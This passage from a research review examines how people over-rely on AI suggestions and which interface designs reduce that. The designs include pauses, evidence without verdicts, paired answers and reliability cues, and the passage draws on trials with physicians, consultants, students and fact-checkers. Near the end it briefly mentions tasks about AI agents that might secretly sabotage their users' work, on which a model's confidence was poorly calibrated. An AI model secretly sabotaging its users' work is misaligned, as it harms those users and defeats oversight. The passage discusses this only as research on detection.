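If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the three cases with errors. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

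The score combines the accuracy of the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps, so a lower score does not by itself show that wrong advice made the physicians reason worse. The abstract gives a separate result for the first-choice diagnosis but none for the evidence.

A rough calculation suggests that the wrong diagnoses explain only part of the drop in scores. If the raters weighted the parts as Goh and colleagues did, diagnoses were worth five of at least 17 points. Losing all five in an extra 18.3% of cases would lower the average score by about five percentage points, but it fell by 14. The rest would have to come from weaker evidence, worse next steps or poorer lists of alternatives in cases where the first choice was still right. So the written evidence may well have been worse, unless the raters used other weights or marked down sound evidence because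 it supported a wrong diagnosis.

Even then, the evidence would only be worse than evidence written with good advice, because the comparison group could take correct findings straight from ChatGPT and no group worked unaided. This is part of the objection that the trial shows the effect of bad information.

This trial had no group of unaided physicians, but the other Pakistani trial allows a rough estimate of how they would have scored. If good advice from ChatGPT raised scores by 27.5 points here too, unaided physicians would have scored about 57%. The implied score on the cases with planted errors is 57% using the adjusted difference, or 62% using the raw averages. This is only a rough check, because the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty, but it gives no sign that physicians given wrong advice reasoned worse than they would have alone.

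### Consultants with better arguments for the wrong answer

Researchers have to score people's reasons separately from their choices to find out whether the reasons get worse. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In it, 373 consultants worked on a task designed to mislead people who relied on AI. They had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of three clothing brands to invest in. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss those details.

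Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each memo from 1 to 10 for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Time saved | – | 18% | 30% |
| Coherence score | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

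Consultants with AI worked faster and were wrong more often, but their memos were better argued. The group that made the most mistakes also had the highest coherence score.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues analysed the 105 wrong recommendations separately to check whether correct memos alone had raised the average for consultants using AI. Wrong memos written without AI averaged 5.3. Those written with GPT-4 scored about 1.8 points higher, and those from the group with the overview about 1.4 points higher. Wrong memos with AI therefore scored roughly 7, compared with 6.0 for right memos without it, so a manager who picked the most convincing memo would often have picked a wrong one.

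The comparison among wrong answers is less certain than the overall result. If the three groups were about the same size, only around 20 of the 105 wrong memos came from consultants without AI. Most of their colleagues answered correctly, so these 20 may also have been weaker writers. The analysis adjusts for the coherence of an earlier memo each consultant wrote without AI, which helps but may not remove the whole difference.

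The scores also measure more than the case for the chosen brand, because the memos had to propose actions to improve the brand, and GPT-4 can produce sensible marketing ideas for any brand. The graders didn't know the correct answer, so they could reward a persuasive claim that the interviews contradicted. The coherence score is therefore good evidence of how clear and complete the text is, but very little evidence of whether it is true. The score also didn't depend on whether a consultant or GPT-4 had written the sentences.

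GPT-4 is an old model, and current models might well solve this case. They also write better, so their remaining mistakes would probably come with even more polished arguments.

### Legal and student writing

If AI can supply the arguments, people may not understand what they hand in. A trial at the University of Minnesota tested this by taking the AI away partway through. About 100 upper-level law students wrote a memo synthesising a packet of legal materials, answered multiple-choice questions on the materials, applied them to a set of facts in a second memo and revised that memo. One group could use AI for the first memo. Nobody could use it for the questions or the second memo, and everyone could use it for the revision.

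The University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* reports that AI improved the first memo by 50% to 70% and that students finished it faster. According to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, the average student moved from the 25th percentile of quality to the 71st. The groups did about equally well on the comprehension questions, averaging 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers. Students could therefore hand in a much better memo with AI without understanding the material any better or worse.

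The students who had started with AI also wrote better second memos, even though they wrote those unaided. This advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo. It may still be real, because AI may have helped by improving the first memo, which students could presumably draw on for the next task.

Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that weak memos got better and strong ones got worse in the last stage, when everyone revised with AI. The decline in the strong memos may not be due to AI, because some memos score high or low partly by luck, and those scores tend to move towards the average when raters grade a new version. There was no comparison group that revised without AI, so it is unclear how much of the change would have happened anyway. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, adds that fatigue and time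 pressure may have played a part.

In an earlier trial, 127 law students completed six tasks, two without AI and two with each of two AI tools (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Both tools improved the quality of the work. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that undergraduates with AI wrote longer essays with shorter sentences and simpler words, and that independent graders rated them higher. The graders may have been responding partly to style. But the students' test scores also rose by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later, so they seem to have learned something as well.

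None of these studies deliberately gave people wrong suggestions. They show that people can produce better analytic writing with AI, and that doing so once doesn't necessarily harm their understanding. They don't show how people write when the AI has led them to the wrong conclusion.

### Measuring how much of the text comes from AI

Comprehension tests are one way to find out whether people have made an argument their own. Another is to compare their text with the AI's. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write two pieces about a short story by O. Henry, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. They then compared each piece with the suggestion in four ways. The simplest, Jaccard similarity, measures shared vocabulary:

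**Jaccard similarity** = different words that appear in both texts ÷ different words that appear in either text

The other three compare grammatical structure, meaning and positive or negative tone. People writing about the same story use some of the same words anyway, so Welzel and Vincent also compared the suggestion with the unaided pieces, whose writers had never seen it.

| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Without AI | With AI |
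|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 (not reliable) |
| Tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

Similarity in meaning was 0.676 for people who had a suggestion and 0.642 for people who had none, so the higher score does not by itself indicate heavy borrowing. The clearest increase was in tone, which people may not notice they are copying. Of the 37 who reported using the suggestion, 22 mentioned taking direction from it and only ten mentioned wording or paraphrase.

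The increases were larger in the analytical task, where the AI gave a full answer, than in the creative task, where it gave bullet points. Welzel and Vincent attribute this to the form of the help, but each task came with only one form, so the task itself could explain the difference.

Measures like these could flag copied rationales that raters would miss on the reporting form. They would also raise false alarms. "This is incitement" and "This is not incitement" share three of four words, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.75, although one accepts the suggestion and the other rejects it. Rationales from two users who quote the same threatening sentence will also look similar, even if neither user relied on the AI.

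Welzel and Vincent measured what they call "adoption", which they distinguish from over-reliance. They made sure the suggestions were accurate, and they did not score the quality of the writing. Someone who adopts a good argument may simply have learned from it.

### Reasons for accepting flawed suggestions

The similarity between a person's stated reason and the AI's text does not show whether that reason led to their choice. An experiment that varied whether people had to give reasons comes closer to showing this. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), 129 students in a data science course drafted a research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1. Four suggestions were sound, and the other four contained planted flaws: a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty inference and an unsuitable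 structure. All the students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and half also had to write a brief justification for each decision.

Students who only made choices accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while those who had to give reasons accepted 41%. Acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall (81% without reasons, 86% with them).

Having to write reasons changed some students' choices, which suggests that those students looked for a reason before deciding, rather than choosing first and finding one afterwards. The requirement may instead have just made them slow down and read. Tao and colleagues say that their design can't identify the mechanism.

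Students often gave weak reasons for accepting flawed suggestions. The most common kind was a vague endorsement such as "it's reasonable". Others appealed to a general rule without checking whether it applied. One student defended the fictitious references with the words "extra evidence always nice". Some repeated the AI's claims, particularly that the unsuitable structure would improve the flow of the proposal.

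Students who rejected flawed suggestions did not always give better reasons than those who accepted them. Most who rejected the faulty inference identified the error, but many who rejected the irrelevant data source or the unsuitable structure just called the change unnecessary. Some wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. Their decisions were right, but a rater would have given their reasons almost no marks.

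We can't attribute these poor reasons to the AI, because nobody collected comparable justifications from students working without it. The students had to write eight short justifications for a class exercise, and they might have been just as brief without AI.

### Whether explained suggestions make reasons worse

To test whether explained suggestions make people's written reasons worse than those they write unaided, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work alone, with unexplained suggestions, or with explained suggestions, and make some of the suggestions wrong. Raters who don't know which group each text came from would then score the reasons separately from the choice.

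| | Unaided group | Misleading AI help | Reasons scored apart from the choice | Written reasons with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sekwenz and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No reliable difference from unaided |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Better than unaided |
| Goh and colleagues | Yes | Not planted | No | About the same as unaided |
| LLM-trained physicians | Yes | Not planted | No | Better than unaided |
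| Physicians given planted errors | No | Yes | No | Worse than with good advice |

Only the first two studies have all three features. Neither includes a group that received only suggestions, and neither found that reasons got worse. The study of consultants matches the claim imperfectly because participants could question GPT-4 and have it draft the memo. The reporting experiment is a closer match, but it could have missed a small decline.

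No good evidence supports the claim when it is about the clarity and completeness of the text, and the consultants' memos are evidence against it. AI help may be more likely to make weak decisions look well reasoned. The claim could still be true of the other properties. Raters in both experiments did not check separately whether each stated reason was true, and nobody tested whether people had made the arguments their own or had based their choices on them.

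Researchers could test this without a new rubric. After people submit their reports, an experimenter could hide the AI's rationale and ask them to defend the provision they chose against a specific objection, then show them that a passage they relied on does not meet the legal definition and let them choose again. If people who received suggestions with explanations defended their choices less well than unaided people, or kept them more often after their main reason was shown to be wrong, their written reasons would be worse in a way the text alone could not reveal.

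## Interface designs meant to reduce over-reliance

Each explanation of over-reliance suggests its own remedy. If people skip checks to save effort, a form that makes them stop and think should help. If a highlighted answer sways them, hiding it should help more. Testing a remedy therefore also tests the explanation behind it, though often weakly, because most designs change several things at once.

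| Design | What the user of the reporting form would see | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Section 111, but only after she has waited, asked for it or chosen a provision herself | Too little effort, or anchoring |
| Evaluative AI | Arguments for and against section 111, section 130 and others | Fixation on one option |
| Evidence without a verdict | Relevant passages and legal points | The pull of the AI's answer |
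| Two candidate answers | Sections 111 and 130, each with a rationale | Fixation on one option |
| Reliability cue | Section 111 with a red or green light | Not knowing which suggestions to check |

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides most remedies for over-reliance into two kinds. Some, such as cognitive forcing and evaluative AI, get people to weigh the evidence themselves, and others show people how reliable the system is. Either kind can reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions just by making people ignore the AI, so a fair test must also count the correct suggestions they reject.

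### Pausing and deciding first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI suggestions. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some people worked alone, and some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs showed the suggestion only on request, after a 30-second wait, or after the person had given a first answer.

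| Found the right ingredient | Unaided | Explained suggestion | With forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (implied) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The middle row can be calculated from the other two, because the AI was wrong on three of every 12 meals. Compared with explained suggestions alone, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. Across all meals, the gain and loss nearly cancelled out. At these rates, forcing would raise average accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 80% of the time.

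Forcing moved people's accuracy almost half of the way towards the unaided level when the AI was wrong, but only about a sixth of the way when it was right. If people had only ignored the AI more often, these fractions should have been equal. People therefore seem to have become more selective, which suggests that they can spot some wrong suggestions but often don't look. The five-point loss when the AI was right is a rough estimate, though, and the true loss could be zero or more than ten points. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing were still far less accurate than people without AI.

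The experiment can't separate lack of effort from anchoring. Only one of the three designs required people to give a first answer, but people can also form a view while waiting, and the three designs did not differ reliably.

A 30-second wait per decision adds 50 minutes over 100 decisions. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than plain explained suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences were not reliable. Forcing may help some people more than others. When Buçinca and colleagues scored both the ingredient and its replacement, forcing raised accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thought. Among the rest, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a reliable gain. When only the ingredient was scored, the two groups gained about equally.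 Participants picked their answers from lists and did not write down their reasons.

Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two ways of combining people with an AI that was right 77% of the time across ten datasets. In one, a person answered first and then saw the AI's advice. In the other, a second person, working independently, settled any disagreement between the first person and the AI. People who saw the advice were better at rejecting it when it was wrong, but they seldom changed their minds when it correctly contradicted them. Right advice was much more common than wrong advice, so the tie-breaking method was more accurate.

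People who are more confident in their first answer are less likely to switch to the AI's. Cohen and colleagues examined 206 cases in which students' first answers to the visual puzzles differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after adjustment for whether the student and the AI were right. *First Impressions* (2026), on AI summaries of product reviews, reports that the summaries influenced people most when they came first and often changed nobody's opinion when they came after other customers' reviews. The order effects in the melanoma experiment pointed the same way, but less clearly. Answering first thus protects people from the AI's errors partly by reducing the AI's influence on them in general.

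Other forcing designs require users to answer questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

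People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. This was the only reliable difference in over-reliance, and neither group did clearly better than people who had no questions. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they rejected sound drafts or in how much effort they reported. People found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that chose between the two kinds by user approval would pick the what-if questions, despite the greater over-reliance.

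In a second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusts for differences between people, the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy instead of the highest. The difference between tasks with and without errors also reverses, which suggests that the analysis may have counted inaccurate answers as accurate. If so, the assumptions questions may have worked better than the raw comparisons imply. The researchers measured over-reliance by whether people's written feedback identified the error, and did not code how well people argued.

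### Arguments for and against several options

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that cognitive forcing doesn't solve the main problem. He imagines two friends, Bluster, who always gives an opinion and then defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what counts for and against it. He compares conventional explainable AI to Bluster, and says cognitive forcing only adds a pause to Bluster's approach. At a talk, all but three of more than 100 people said they would prefer Prudence, but this doesn't show which friend would improve their decisions.

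Miller argues that recommendations don't fit the way people decide, and cites a study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did little better. The best trainees quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. An AI suggestion with an explanation doesn't help with that search, because it gives only reasons for its own answer. Even an explanation of why the AI chose A over B compares everything with A.

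In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three likely ones without ranking them. A doctor who suspects one of the three can see that the lesion's colour and location support that diagnosis and that its asymmetric shape counts against it. Miller intends this approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. He accepts that it will probably take more thought than a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence.

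Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea in the house-price experiment mentioned earlier. They asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The AI's prediction was wrong for half the houses. All three groups saw how strongly features such as age and location counted for or against a price, but only one group saw the AI's prediction.

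| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Agreement with wrong predictions fell by about 20 points in both of the last two columns. Hiding the prediction therefore seems to have caused the fall, and evidence for the other prices added nothing to it. The additional evidence helped when the AI was right. People who saw evidence for only the hidden prediction disagreed with the AI 41% of the time when it was right, partly because they couldn't tell which price the evidence supported. With evidence for all three prices, the figure fell to 24%. These results give clearer support to the idea that a visible answer attracts people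 than to Miller's account of fixation.

When the AI's prediction was right, people shown evidence for all three prices still did 6.6 points worse than people shown the prediction with an explanation. There was also no unaided group, so it is unknown how many of the mistakes people would have made alone.

Evaluative AI fails when its evidence is misleading. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw evidence for all three prices (low, medium and high) wrongly chose medium. Sekwenz and colleagues planted errors of this kind in their evaluative form, and a quarter of its users still chose a wrong provision.

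In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for all prices referred to the evidence more often than the other groups did. Le and colleagues coded whether the explanations drew on the AI's evidence or the house's features, but did not grade the quality of the explanations.

Kornowicz got a less favourable result later the same year. In his experiment, 375 people each judged how likely it was that each of four individuals had an above-median income. He scored their estimates with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an above-median income, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

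| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence on both sides | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence on request) | 0.230 | 52 |

The group using evaluative AI had the worst average score, although the differences between groups were not statistically reliable. Its members took about ten seconds longer per estimate than people working alone or with a bare recommendation, a statistically reliable difference. Kornowicz compared average scores and did not separate responses to right and wrong advice, so a loss on right advice could have hidden a gain on wrong advice.

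Differences between the experiments could explain why one favoured evaluative AI and the other did not. Le's AI was wrong half of the time, and Kornowicz's a quarter of the time. If the figures from the house-price experiment held at Kornowicz's error rate, people would accept about five fewer wrong predictions in 100 cases but reject about five more right ones, so there would be no net benefit. The number of possible answers also matters, because when there are only two, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so evaluative AI can't introduce an alternative that a person has overlooked.

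Only 63% of Kornowicz's evaluative group opened the evidence for every estimate, which may also have mattered. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw the same evidence automatically also did not do reliably better than people without AI. Perhaps they found the evidence hard to use, since each individual had 20 characteristics, compared with six for each house.

When participants later described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics and those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. The other AI groups also mentioned fewer than the unaided group. People with AI may have thought less about the individuals, or they may only have had the AI to talk about as well. Kornowicz did not collect written reasons for individual decisions.

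### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues varied which parts of an AI's output fact-checkers could see. The AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and judged whether a sentence was accurate. The table shows how often the fact-checkers were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences, where the AI did worse than people working alone.

| What fact-checkers saw | AI right | AI wrong |
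|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and judgements | 86% | Reliably worse than with no help |
| Two full outputs that argued for opposite judgements | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Showing fact-checkers only quotations helped them when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. When the AI was right, fact-checkers did about seven points better with its full output, including its reasoning and judgements, than with quotations alone. They lost that advantage when the AI was wrong.

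Showing the AI's overall judgement caused statistically reliable harm when the AI's reasoning or confidence accompanied it, but not when the judgement appeared alone. This fits the view that people find explanations persuasive, although the difference between a reliable harm and one just short of reliable can be small.

Jain and colleagues point out that an AI can find good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. A reader who sees only the evidence can then draw the right one, which may explain why quotations did no harm when the AI was wrong. Hiding the verdict offered less protection in the house-price experiment and the reporting form because the evidence or arguments favoured the wrong answer. A quotation from a web page also makes sense without a verdict, whereas the people who saw evidence for a hidden house price often couldn't interpret it and relied on their own knowledge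 instead.

The benefit did not last into a later round with the same pool of fact-checkers, whose unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output with judgements and confidence reduced it. As people get better at a task, help that used to make up for their lack of skill can distract them. The fact-checkers chose from fixed ratings, so nobody scored written reasons in either round.

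### Two candidate answers

If people over-rely on AI because they fixate on a single answer, showing them two should reduce the influence of each. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for its two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each. The questions covered factual research, long stories, science, logic and detecting deceptive AI behaviour. The main comparison used 122 questions on which the model had low confidence.

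| | Unaided | With two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's own answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% (not a reliable gain) |

The design thus showed no loss in either row. The researchers still see over-reliance, because people gained much more when the model was right. By Jain and colleagues' stricter definition, people did not over-rely on average, because they did no worse than they would have alone. The experiment also had no group that saw only one answer, so it can't show that two answers are better than one.

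Xu, Dahmani and colleagues looked at the majority answer to each of the 191 questions from which the 122 came, because averages can hide questions on which the suggestions misled people.

| | Majority did well | Majority did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither suggested answer right | 18: answered correctly anyway | 15: over-reliance, as the unaided majority was right |
| One suggested answer right | 24: adopted it | 20: under-reliance, as they missed it |

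Under-reliance was slightly more common than over-reliance. This compares counts of selected questions rather than rates, and only a few people answered each question. Different people answered with and without help, so some majorities would have changed by chance.

The cases suggest that help works when it makes checking easier. On questions about long stories, people who saw a suggested answer knew what to look for and could then find the passage that settled the question. On tedious questions, people sometimes used a wrong suggestion to avoid work they could have done correctly. Both patterns fit the checking model better than they fit fixation.

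Showing people two answers may also fail to prevent some anchoring. When people missed a correct suggestion on hard science and reasoning questions, the correct one was often the second of the two. The researchers suspect that people anchored on the first. People may also have read the order as a ranking, in which case preferring the first answer was reasonable.

Jain's fact-checkers did not benefit from seeing arguments for both "accurate" and "inaccurate", perhaps because these were the only possible answers, so showing both ruled nothing out. The amount of text may also have discouraged them. When a question has ten options or is open-ended, suggesting two answers narrows the search considerably. The reporting form has a long list of provisions, so its user might benefit from seeing two suggestions, provided that one is section 130. Participants in Xu and Dahmani's experiment gave answers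 and confidence ratings but no reasons.

### Cues about reliability

The checking model implies that people would save the most time and catch the most errors if they knew which suggestions to check. A reliability cue is meant to show them which ones. In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI received six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors.

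Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One showed how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark. The other showed a rating of the recommendation for each case, as a number and a traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models from other families. Reviewers graded the physicians' diagnostic reasoning against an expert rubric without knowing who had seen the cues. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

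Among studies of designs other than evaluative AI, this trial comes closest to measuring people's written reasons. Sekwenz and colleagues found no reliable improvement in written reasons with evaluative AI. As with the earlier rubrics, a higher score in this trial may partly reflect more correct diagnoses. The 7.6-point improvement is an average over three cases with sound advice and three with errors. If all of it came from the cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. The rise could be even larger if the cues also made physicians doubt sound advice and lowered their scores on the other cases.

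In a similar trial described earlier, errors in three of six recommendations lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. If the two trials are comparable, the cues recovered about half of that loss. This would support the view that people over-rely partly because they can't tell where to look. The earlier car-search experiment, in which red figures prompted people to check, also supported that view. But the physicians received both cues together, so the benchmark figure might have made them more careful in general.

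Simpler cues have reduced over-reliance less. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence when it was unsure, but this made no reliable difference compared with showing explained suggestions alone. In the fact-checking study, when the AI's judgement was wrong, people who saw it with an accurate confidence rating did worse than people who had no AI help, even though the AI's confidence was low in every wrong judgement.

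A cue can also be wrong, and then it becomes a second bad suggestion. Suppose that the AI behind the reporting form is right on 80 posts in 100. As in the checking model, a check corrects 60% of wrong suggestions and spoils 3% of right ones. Without a cue, the user checks half of the posts at random. With one, she checks only those with a red light, which also appears on 10% of right suggestions. (These numbers are invented.)

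| Cue | Posts she checks | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 84.8 |
| Red on 80% of errors | 24 | 89.4 |
| Red on 30% of errors | 14 | 83.4 |

The good cue raises her accuracy and halves her work. The poor one also saves time, but she makes more mistakes than she would without it, because a green light leads her to skip checks she would otherwise have made. At these rates, the cue must flag at least 42% of the errors to avoid lowering her accuracy.

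Cues are most likely to fail when the models that produce them share the mistake. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues measured whether GPT-5-mini was more confident when it was right. Across their mix of tasks, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. On tasks that involved detecting deceptive behaviour by an AI, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. On one set of those tasks, about AI agents that might be secretly sabotaging their users' work, the model was wrong about 40% of the time and still highly confident. Ratings from three other models would help only if at least some of them detected what the first model had missed.
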